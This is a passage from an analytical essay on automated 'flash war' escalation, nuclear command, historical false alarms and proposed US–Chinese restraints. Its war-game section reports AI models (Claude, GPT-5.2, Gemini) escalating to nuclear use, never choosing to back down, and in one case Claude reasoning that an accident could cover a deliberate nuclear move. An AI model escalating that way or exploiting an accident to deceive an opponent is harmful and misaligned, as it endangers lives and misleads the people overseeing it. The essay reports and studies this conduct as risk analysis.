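In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the contested area. In 76%, the fighting escalated to threats against cities. The table gives each model's record, with percentages as shares of the games it played. Wins and losses exclude games a model played against itself.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
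|---|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses without a deadline | 6–0 | 0–4 | 1–3 |
| Wins and losses with a deadline | 2–4 | 6–2 | 3–5 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached threats against cities | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser nuclear action. In one of those cases, it had chosen several tactical strikes, which it described as controlled and strictly limited to military targets.

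Deadlines changed which model won. Nine games could run for 40 turns, while the other twelve had a limit of 12, 15 or 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against another model when there was no deadline, but under a deadline it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight.

GPT-5.2's opponents had learned to expect restraint. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier failure to act on a nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe without time limits may behave very differently with them, so tests should include both conditions.

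In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options for backing down, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, in about 7% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

The games also show that escalation depends heavily on which response rules are paired. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini were threatening cities within 16 turns. GPT-5.2 played 40 turns of the same scenario against itself and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Turns came at the same pace in both games. In the terms of the feedback model, k was above 1 for Claude and Gemini and 1 or less for the two copies of GPT-5.2, although this compares only two games.

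The scoring rewarded escalation, so a restrained model was almost bound to lose, and its defeats are weak evidence that restraint would fail in a real crisis. The deadlines limited the number of turns but not the time to think about each one, so they tested how models behave when defeat is near, not how they decide in eight seconds. The scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming instructions. In one, both players read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

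Chance is a less likely explanation, though 21 games is a small sample. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models, and all six wins came in the eight games with deadlines. If the wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, this would happen only about 3% of the time.

Newer versions have replaced all three models, and Payne warned that successors might behave differently. The games also resemble a flash war less than their results suggest. The software that controls a ship's gun or a drone swarm follows much simpler rules and doesn't reason about its reputation. Language models are more likely to advise a commander or summarise intelligence, and the complete absence of concessions in the games is worrying for those roles. An adviser that never suggests backing down would raise k even if a person made every decision.

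The accidents, which occurred in 86% of the games, are these games' closest parallel to Altmann and Sauer's example of a glint of sunlight. A model that had an accident could have told its opponent about it, but sometimes the models exploited the confusion instead. At one point, Claude reasoned that its accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move.

### What slows a physical war

The main objection to the idea of a flash war is that weapons take time to reach their targets. If each side waits for an attack to land before it responds, the flight time alone can give people plenty of time to intervene. The table shows how long 26 responses would take if each requires one second for the software's decision plus the weapon's flight time. If k is 1.2, 26 responses are enough for a hundredfold rise. The distances and speeds are illustrative.

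| | Time per response | 26 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Drones 500 m apart, weapon at 500 m/s | 2 s | 52 s |
| Ships 10 km apart, missile at 900 m/s | 12 s | 5 min |
| Bases 500 km apart, cruise missile at 250 m/s | 33 min | 14 h |

Governments could hold several meetings during the exchange between the distant bases. The captains of the two ships would have five minutes in all, while their crews fought fires. The drones' operators could do almost nothing.

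Distance offers this protection only if each side waits for the impact before responding. If each side's system fired as soon as it detected the other's launch, the two bases could also complete 26 rounds of launches in less than a minute, and the first cruise missile would have flown only 13 km by then. People would have half an hour to understand what was coming, but no way to call most of the missiles back. Letting a system strike across a border like this would be reckless, and no government is known to have done so.

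Ammunition also limits the exchange. Suppose two forces have 100 missiles each, the first act is a single missile, and k is 1.2. Both run out at around the 20th response. This caps the damage, unlike in a model where the exchange grows forever. But at two seconds per response, they run out after 40 seconds, before anyone has decided to stop.

A flash war is unlikely to stay that fast for long, because resupply takes days or weeks. The more plausible danger is a flash battle, in which two forces destroy much of each other in about a minute and their governments must then decide how to respond to the deaths. The governments would make those decisions at human speed, but the decisions would be harder than those they faced before the battle, and each side might believe that the other had fired first.

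Two forces with authority to fire on each other automatically have hardly ever faced each other in a crisis. Sceptics can also point out that no flash war is on record, but that is therefore little guide to how such a meeting would go. Warships have carried automatic guns for decades, but a Phalanx shoots at the incoming missile and not at the ship that launched it. Its fire gives the other side's weapons nothing to react to, so no loop can form between such guns, however many navies install them. In Ukraine both armies use drones that steer themselves, but people still choose most of the targets, and the war was under way long before such drones became common.

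### Cyber operations and forces in close contact

In cyberspace, a command can cross an ocean in about a tenth of a second, so travel time offers almost no protection. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation argues that defenders will inevitably have to leave people out of defensive decisions because attackers will use automated systems too, and that doing so can increase the risk of crises and escalation.

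However, most automated cyber defences resemble the Phalanx because they block or disconnect things without attacking anyone. A loop needs software that strikes back. Attackers often route their operations through other people's computers, so an automatic counter-attack could hit a hospital or a company in a third country, a problem that a missile battery seldom has.

Cyber weapons can run out too. A serious attack usually depends on access gained beforehand or on a flaw the victim hasn't fixed, and it may work only once. An automated exchange could use up months of preparation in seconds and then stall. A cyber flash war is easier to start than a physical one but perhaps harder to sustain, unless AI can find new flaws as fast as both sides use them up. The greater danger may be a cyberattack that blinds sensors or cuts communications. The victim's armed forces could take it for the first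 step of an invasion, and they would have lost some of their means of checking.

Physical forces come closest to the two-second case when they operate side by side, as American and Chinese ships and aircraft do in the western Pacific. Uncrewed vessels are joining them under rules written for crewed ones. In 2024, Breaking Defense reported on a war game about this problem convened by Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at CNAS, who found the existing rules inadequate or ambiguous for uncrewed craft. For example, the law of the sea requires a ship to keep a lookout at all times, which a vessel without a crew can't do in the usual sense. US-Chinese agreements on safe encounters explicitly cover only crewed ships and aircraft.

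A captain who sees a foreign destroyer turn sharply can call its bridge and ask why. An uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to ask, and its sharp turn may mean that it is avoiding a fishing net, obeying a distant operator or starting an attack. If software on the other side classifies the turn, even a glint of sunlight could plausibly trigger an armed response.

States can also let an incident go more easily when the aircraft they lose has no crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved strikes and then called them off, saying that they might have killed 150 people when Iran had shot down only an unmanned aircraft. That decision took most of a day and would have been much harder if the drone's escorts had already fired back automatically.

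Horowitz lists the speed of AI-enabled warfare and the bypassing of human "firebreaks" among the potential dangers, but he argues that strategic stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government that learns it has lost a dozen ships in a minute-long flash battle can wait for an explanation if it is sure its nuclear forces are safe. If the battle has also destroyed some of the radars or submarines those forces depend on, waiting will look much more dangerous.

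## Nuclear forces and the fear of losing too quickly

Nuclear retaliation requires surviving weapons, a leader with the authority to order their use, and a working communications link between the two. A fast conventional war can endanger all three before anyone fires a nuclear weapon.

The danger is greater where conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. Klare notes that the major powers use the same early-warning and communications links for both, for economy and convenience. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment calls this "entanglement". An attacker who wants only to blind the enemy's air defences may therefore blind its nuclear command as well. The victim can't tell whether the attacker intended this, and a nuclear first strike might well begin the same way.

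A government that fears losing its chance to retaliate can adopt launch on warning, which means firing its nuclear missiles after detecting an attack but before the attack lands. This gives up the chance to find out whether the attack was real. The government can also delegate launch authority in advance, so that a commander elsewhere can fire if contact with the capital is lost, but it then gives up central control. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated this authority in various circumstances. A third option is to let a machine order the launch, which can have both drawbacks.

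Horowitz argues that fear of fast conventional warfare could make launch on warning and delegation more attractive. Sullivan reports in *NTI Seminar* that Horowitz warned at an earlier seminar that fear of a quick defeat could also lead governments to automate their ability to strike first.

The time to decide on a nuclear response is short even without a conventional war. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Suppose that warning centres need five minutes to detect and assess a launch, that calling the president and explaining the options takes another five, and that missile crews need five to receive the order and fire. The president then has 15 minutes to decide. If the missile comes from a submarine near the coast and arrives in 15 minutes, the president has no time to decide.

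Advisers can also miss the call. According to Arms Control Today's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, officials have held such calls when North Korea and other countries fired missiles or prepared to, but some of the president's main advisers often learned of the call too late to join. At times no adviser joined, and the president could talk only to the head of Strategic Command.

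### Each side's fear of the other's fear

A frightened government may strike even before its sensors detect anything, because it expects the other side to strike. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players who understood this predicament could still fall victim to it. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot.

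Schelling described the result as a "multiplier" effect, and a simple model shows how one could work. Suppose each side has a 2% chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and adds to that a fraction b of the chance that the other will attack. Then:

Chance of attack = 2% × (1 + b + b² + …) = 2% / (1 − b)

The term with b represents fear of the other side's own motives, and the term with b² represents fear of the other side's fear. If b is 0.5, the chance of attack doubles to 4%. If b is 0.9, it reaches 20%. If b is 1 or more, the chance keeps growing until an attack is certain.

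The size of b depends largely on how much a side gains by striking first instead of second. Suppose a country suffers 100 points of damage if its rival strikes first, and none if there is peace. If the country could destroy most of its rival's weapons and suffer only 20 points of damage in return, attacking looks better than waiting once the chance of an enemy attack exceeds 20%. If the rival could still do 95 points of damage, the threshold rises to 95%. A short decision window also raises b, because the country has less time to find out whether its fear is justified.

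Second-strike capability therefore calms both sides. A state that has it can wait, and its rival knows that attacking would gain little and that the state is in no hurry to strike. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* argued for forces that could survive an attack and so wouldn't have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first warning.

This reasoning can reverse ordinary ideas about disarmament. Schelling (1980) made this point about limits on missile numbers in *The strategy of conflict*. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If both sides have 200 missiles, an attacker who fires them all leaves the victim with about 100, barely enough. If both have 800, the victim keeps about 400, and the attacker would need 2,400 missiles to reduce that number to 100. The higher limit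 is safer in this respect, although a war would be worse if it happened anyway.

### False alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated attack got into the live US warning system, and screens at American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him aboard. Officers checked the radars and satellites that fed the system and found that none had detected a launch. The alarm lasted about six minutes.

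On 3 June 1980 the displays again showed incoming missiles, but the numbers kept changing and different command posts saw different figures. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers again found nothing on the sensors themselves. A second false alarm followed three days later. A faulty 46-cent computer chip had caused both by putting random digits into messages that should have reported zero missiles.

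Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA, describes in his memoirs how one of these alarms nearly reached the president. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 220 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to decide. He was about a minute from telephoning the president when the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Accounts differ on whether this was in 1979 or 1980, though the time of the call fits June 1980 better.

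The Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. A new satellite system, Oko, reported one American missile and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the alarms. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to report within minutes, before ground radars could have detected a missile over the horizon. He reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Schwartz and Horowitz write that a different report could have led Soviet leaders to order immediate retaliation. Some specialists doubt that the leaders would have fired without confirmation from radar.

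In the American cases, people could check sensors that were unaffected by the fault in the display, and a second look is most useful when such sensors are available. Petrov had only his own judgement of what an attack would look like. None of the alarms came during a conventional war between the two countries. If one had, the radars that disproved the 1979 attack might already have been destroyed or jammed, and an attack would have seemed much more likely even before the alarm.

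A government's suspicions can also bias the warnings its software produces. In the same period, the Soviet Union used a program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz report that officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their fears. Its results contributed to a scare in November 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

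### Perimeter

The Soviet Union also prepared for the possibility that its leaders would die before they could respond. Its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it would then check whether its communications link to the leadership still worked and, if not, transfer launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. In Horowitz's account, the system would also launch rockets that transmitted the order to fire.

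Someone had to switch Perimeter on first, presumably in a crisis. By most accounts a person also made the final decision, so the system automated the delegation of authority more than the launch. Horowitz notes disagreement about how the system worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

People also disagree about whether the system made war more likely. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, later argued that it gave leaders more time to decide. A leader who saw an ambiguous warning could turn it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack proved real. Without it, the leader might have felt forced to launch on warning. His argument is good as long as the sensors can tell a nuclear attack from a large accident combined with a communications failure. Moscow kept the system secret, so it can't have been meant mainly to deter Washington.

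In 2019 the Americans Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster and stealthier weapons were leaving the United States so little time to respond that it might need an automated strategic response based on AI. Very few scholars agree with them.

### Arguments about AI and nuclear stability

Horowitz's 2026 article sets out the case that AI will undermine nuclear stability and the case that it won't. He thinks both could be right at different times, and says there is too little evidence yet for even a weak empirical claim.

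Early warning is the most obvious use of AI. Software could recognise a missile launch sooner, but developers would have to train it on simulated data because there have been no nuclear missile attacks. An enemy might hack or deceive it. A military that trusted it completely might also employ fewer watch officers, or none, which could leave nobody to question a false alarm as Petrov did. Horowitz replies that a military has little reason to automate its warning system fully. Armed forces test critical systems strictly, want control over their most destructive weapons, and know that algorithms fail. Leaders also dislike limiting their own options.

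AI might also help an attacker find the weapons meant to survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and submarines. Horowitz doubts that finding them would be enough. If a truck can drive at 50 km/h and the attacker's missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the truck could be anywhere within 25 km of where the attacker last saw it. If each warhead destroys trucks within 5 km, the attacker would need at least 25 warheads to cover that circle and destroy a single truck. If the missile took six minutes, the attacker would need only one. Faster weapons, or missiles that receive updates in flight, would therefore matter as much as better surveillance. Submarines are even harder to track, because the small underwater drones that might search for them have little power and can barely communicate.

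Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis.

Some states might put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could in theory wait for years off an enemy coast, though its status is disputed. The United States chose to have a crew aboard its new B-21 bomber, at least for nuclear missions. An uncrewed vehicle has nobody aboard to question an order or notice a fault. But it can stay out much longer than a crewed one, which could give a country with few weapons more confidence that some would survive an attack.

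Horowitz responds to concerns about the speed of conventional war by arguing that nuclear planners already expect to be losing badly and short of time when they consider using nuclear weapons. He accepts that shared command systems complicate this. Planning for a conventional defeat is little help to a government that has lost its radars and doesn't know why.

### Overconfidence, distrust and experience

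In Horowitz's life cycle, people first trust a new technology too much, then too little, and finally learn from experience what to expect of it. As an example of excessive distrust, he cites leading Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though faster-firing ones were ready.

For nuclear forces, the period of overconfidence is the most dangerous, because officers may believe a false warning. Distrust is also risky, because officers may ignore software that has correctly identified a warning as false. But Horowitz thinks a little distrust could protect against automation bias. He also expects the danger to be greatest at an intermediate level of progress, when the software is impressive enough to deploy but still has serious faults.

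The last stage may be hard to reach with nuclear warning systems. The crew of an automatic ship gun can fire it at target drones every year and see how often it hits. Officers who use a nuclear warning system learn from its false alarms, but they have never seen it tested by a real attack. They could come to judge accurately how often it raises false alarms and still not know how likely it is to miss a real attack.

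Horowitz concludes that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. A state that can still retaliate the day after an attack gains little from a system that responds in seconds and might be wrong. He adds that authoritarian leaders may take more risks, because they distrust their own officers, who could refuse a launch order that a machine would carry out.

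### North Korea, Pakistan and Russia

Horowitz names North Korea and Pakistan as states that might find automation more tempting. North Korea fits best because it has far fewer weapons than the United States and little ability to see an attack coming, and because South Korea openly plans to target its leaders in a war. A law North Korea adopted in September 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. "Automatically" may refer to standing orders for officers rather than to a machine, so the law is better evidence of delegation than of automation.

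A simple calculation suggests why command is a worry. Suppose a country has 50 missiles and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. Five survive on average, and the chance that at least one survives is 99.5%. But if only the leader can order a launch, and the leader has a 50% chance of dying in the first minutes, the chance of any retaliation falls to about half. Delegating launch authority or having a machine give the order would bring it back to 99.5%, but either would also create a new way to start a war by mistake.

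Pakistan is a weaker example. It has smaller conventional forces than India and less room to retreat, but it has publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons, and it waited for an explanation when an Indian missile landed on its territory in 2022. But public support is easy to give, and the missile landed in peacetime.

Russia doesn't fit this pattern neatly. It has thousands of warheads and missile submarines at sea, yet it has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons than the United States has. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's belief that its conventional forces are inferior, which makes it rely more on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union likewise built Perimeter when it had tens of thousands of warheads. A large arsenal evidently doesn't reassure leaders who doubt that anyone will survive to give the order, so confidence in a second strike also requires confidence in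 the chain of command.

### Automation as a threat

A state might also automate its nuclear forces to frighten others, even if its own second strike is secure. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that each day has a small, known chance of starting a total war. The box runs until the enemy gives in, and its owner can't stop it sooner. A threat to start the war deliberately would be hard to believe, but the box can start it without its owner deciding to. If the daily chance is 1%, the chance of war within 30 days is 26%.

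Schwartz and Horowitz tested a related idea in three survey experiments in Britain. All participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without explicitly mentioning nuclear weapons. Participants then read a version in which he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO has ignored this warning. In the human-controlled version, Putin controls the launch. In the automated version, AI would launch the weapon if Russia's warning systems detected a violation. British and American intelligence confirms that this system is switched on.

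The first study had 800 members of the public and the second about 1,060. Each saw one of the two explicit threats. In the third, 117 members of Parliament saw both in random order. The first study included an explicit statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, which the later studies left out to make the test harder. The table shows how the automated threat compared with the human-controlled one.

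| | Public, 2023 | Public, early 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental use | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first study, 35% of participants thought nuclear use was more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54% to 45%. Explicit threats also made people see Russia as more dangerous and want more military spending, so a government that makes them may be worse off later.

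The case for automated threats is weaker. MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 39% in both explicit versions, yet were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz speculate that the MPs were less sure of their estimates or thought backing down would be easier to justify. A real government would also struggle to prove that its system was on and that nobody could override it, a large obstacle that the scenario removes. Even so, the experiments expose a gap in Horowitz's later conclusion, because a state with a perfectly secure second strike could still want an automated threat if it expected its opponents to give in.

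### What nuclear powers have promised

In January 2022 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly reaffirmed that they did not target their nuclear weapons at one another. Their statement, the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), did not mention AI. That August the United States, Britain and France made the first joint promise about human control. They promised to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

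In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. Their statement is narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. A president who ordered a launch based on a fully automated warning would comply with the 2024 statement but arguably break the 2022 promise.

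The Arms Control Association records that India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. In May the Trump administration repeated the American commitment, including the part about informing decisions. Russia also reported that year that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, though it has opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements. Pakistan supports the principle too, so seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now endorsed some version of it. The association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea.

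No treaty has followed. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. None of the four points listed in HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China* concerned AI. Trump said only that he and Xi agreed AI guardrails were good (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). On 4 December the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear states to ensure human control of all weapons, but all nine of those states had boycotted the conference (The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*).

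The existing promises are also vague. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found no shared understanding of terms such as "human in the loop" and "human control". None of the promises rules out launch on warning, so a leader with only a few minutes to respond to a false alarm could start a nuclear war without breaking any of them.

War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) argues that keeping a person involved does little to prevent an unintended launch. It proposes that states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental launch and judge their whole command systems against it, much as regulators do with nuclear power stations. The limit would have to be very low, because even a chance of one in 1,000 per year adds up to about 5% over 50 years. Showing that a system met the limit would also be hard, because accidental launches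 have never happened and the systems are secret.

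## Agreements and designs that could slow the exchange

A restraint can make a fast exchange less dangerous only if it allows more time to decide or makes the response smaller. A promise that a person will always make the decision doesn't give that person more time. A restraint is more useful if a rival can verify it, and even more so if it still helps after one side has broken it. Few measures do all of this, and a state can adopt several of the best on its own.

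### Limits a state can set on its own weapons

The simplest limit is to let machines shoot down incoming objects and leave any fire at launchers, ships or bases to people. As with the Phalanx, this gives the other side's weapons nothing to react to, though it doesn't lengthen the time available to respond. The limit also has little military downside, because seconds matter most in interception and retaliation can usually wait. A rival can check part of it, since a gun with a range of two kilometres can't hit a ship 20 kilometres away, whatever software it runs. A long-range missile battery is less reassuring. The limit also won't protect friendly pilots if the software mistakes an aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot accidents show.

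A force that does want automatic return fire can cap the number of missiles its software may fire before a person must approve more. In the earlier example, a single missile sets off responses two seconds apart, each 1.2 times as large as the last, and both sides use up their 100 missiles in about 40 seconds. If the side that was hit first caps its automatic fire at nine missiles, it reaches the cap with its fourth response. The rival answers once more and then has nothing left to react to, so the exchange stops after 16 seconds and about 21 missiles, even though the rival has no cap.

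A cap of this kind is a circuit breaker for one side. A state can pause its own return fire while someone checks what happened, and keep intercepting in the meantime, though Scharre told Rodriguez that he doesn't know how anyone would put a speed limit on war as a whole.

Whether a pause before striking back is worth it depends on the probability q that the attack is real, the damage M from striking back by mistake, and the extra damage L from waiting if the attack is real. Pausing is better when (1 − q) × M is greater than q × L, or equivalently when q is below M / (M + L).

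| Damage from a mistaken strike (M) | Damage from waiting (L) | Pause if the probability of a real attack is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 100 | 300 | 25% |

In the earlier example, a single alarm meant a real attack only 9% of the time, so the force should pause in all three cases. When the crew believed that one contact in ten was hostile, the same alarm meant a real attack 92% of the time, and pausing looked wrong in all three. If that belief is mistaken, as it was on the Vincennes, the crew will skip the pause when it would have helped most. So a commander should probably set the pause in peacetime and build it into the weapon, instead of leaving the decision to a frightened crew.

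The table also shows the value of forces that would survive an attack. A fleet that keeps half its ships out of range, or an air force that spreads its aircraft over many bases, loses less by waiting, which lowers L and strengthens the case for a pause. This applies Horowitz's argument about second-strike capability to conventional forces.

These measures benefit the state that adopts them even if its rival does nothing, because much of the damage they prevent would fall on that state. They help it avoid shooting down its own pilots, killing the passengers of an airliner, or entering a war it didn't want. In the two-player game, they raise the value of restraint, so a state needs to be more confident that its rival is automating before it does the same. But an enemy who knows the exact cap or the length of the pause could exploit it. A government might therefore announce that a limit exists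 and keep the number secret, although this would be less reassuring than publishing it.

### American rules on autonomous weapons

The American directive on autonomous weapons requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request operator input. This limits how long a single weapon may keep attacking, but not how often two sides' weapons may fire back at each other. The directive also doesn't ban any particular weapon, as Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense when the department revised it in 2023.

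The directive's waiver for supervised defences looks fairly sensible by the standards used here, because it mainly helps weapons that intercept incoming objects. However, it covers defending a place or vessel, which could include firing at whatever launched the attack.

In June 2026, the president directed the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements in a memorandum known as NSPM-11, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The memorandum's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September. No revised text appears to be public yet, so the 2023 version is the best guide to current policy.

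After this update, the Pentagon must review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the review is also supposed to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, and commanders at every level remain personally accountable. Neither requirement slows a weapon down, and commanders can be accountable for an exchange that ended before they heard about it.

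Annual reviews could tighten the rules as easily as loosen them, but they make the directive a weaker signal to other countries because a planner in Beijing can't know whether the American rules will last another year. DefenseScoop adds that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through its review process, so outsiders can't tell how strictly it applies the rules either.

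### Keeping forces apart

Keeping forces farther apart is one of the few restraints that gives each side more time to respond and is easy to check. Satellites and radars can show where a ship is without anyone inspecting its software. The table uses the earlier example of a missile flying at 900 m/s, allowing 25 seconds for tracking and interception.

| Distance between ships | Distance at which the missile becomes detectable | Left for judgement |
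|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 10 km | None |
| 30 km | 30 km | 8 s |
| 90 km, ship's radar only | 30 km | 8 s |
| 90 km, with a radar aircraft | 90 km | 75 s |

Moving from 10 km to 30 km gives the crew a little time to react where it had none. Moving farther away doesn't help against a low-flying missile unless the crew can also see over the horizon. Drone swarms gain more from even a modest gap. A weapon flying at 500 m/s takes one second to cover 500 metres and 40 seconds to cover 20 km.

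An agreement to keep forces a minimum distance apart also leaves time to respond if one side breaks it. A destroyer moving at 15 m/s needs 22 minutes to cover 20 km, and its approach gives warning. Such an agreement is politically difficult because the American navy sails close to China's coast partly to show that it may, and accepting a fixed distance would look like a concession. Altmann and Sauer consider a broader agreement among the leading powers to limit or rule out encounters between autonomous forces, especially swarms, and to put targets such as nuclear weapons off limits. It is the proposal most directly aimed at speed, but they doubt that any state with autonomous weapons would accept the loss of capability.

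### Hotlines

A hotline can't interrupt a flash battle, because if two ships exchange fire for a minute, the fighting will be over before an officer can find an interpreter. The hotline matters afterwards, when each government has to decide whether the other fired deliberately. It can also help beforehand, if one side reports that it has lost control of a drone boat.

Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, American and Chinese negotiators discussed having each government tell the other if an autonomous system had done something that could look like an attack. Tom's Hardware reported this in *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, citing Reuters. The two governments then agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), don't define an incident, so it isn't clear whether the channel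 covers the military notices discussed earlier.

The greater weakness of hotlines is that a government can stop answering. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China suspended its hotline with the United States. The two countries agreed to reopen it in November 2023, but have used it little since (UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*). China was using silence to show its anger, which makes sense when a government wants the other side to worry but is terrible during an accident. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two countries need a habit of talking before an AI crisis comes.

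### An incidents agreement for machines

By the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships were regularly shadowing each other at close range, and some collided. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required crews to keep clear of each other's formations, to signal their intentions, and not to simulate attacks, for example by aiming guns at a passing ship. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. The agreement didn't limit the number or type of ships, and it set no minimum distance, although the Soviet side had wanted one.

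Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on this model, a forum where states would share information about deploying military systems that use machine learning. It could build on existing talks between the United States and China about encounters at sea. He also points to the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a set of voluntary norms that 60 countries have endorsed.

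Sharing information is useful, but rules of behaviour would probably help more. The parties could agree on how an uncrewed boat signals that it has lost its control link, how near it may come to a crewed ship, and which manoeuvres count as a simulated attack. Such rules would reduce the number of ambiguous movements that software has to classify, so fewer exchanges would start. Checking compliance wouldn't require anyone to reveal code, because a captain can see and film a drone boat turning towards the ship.

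Rules of this kind also remain fairly useful when one side breaks them. A navy that keeps its own boats at a distance still avoids some accidents if its rival doesn't. A clear rule makes a breach easier to interpret, because a boat that ignores an agreed signal looks more suspicious than one that had no signal to give. But a boat with broken software looks the same as one with hostile orders, so the navies would still need a way to contact each other.

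### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

In late 2026 the US and Chinese governments are meeting often but have made few firm commitments. Their militaries agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss it. Shortly before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department still disagreed about how much to promise, according to South China Morning Post sources cited by i24NEWS. Nobody seems to have announced a signing since.

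The maritime talks are more established and rest on a 1998 agreement. China suspended them, along with the hotline, in August 2022. UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda* reports that they resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since. Officers met again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and reviewed how the two forces had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)). These talks are the obvious place to add rules for uncrewed craft, but neither government has announced any.

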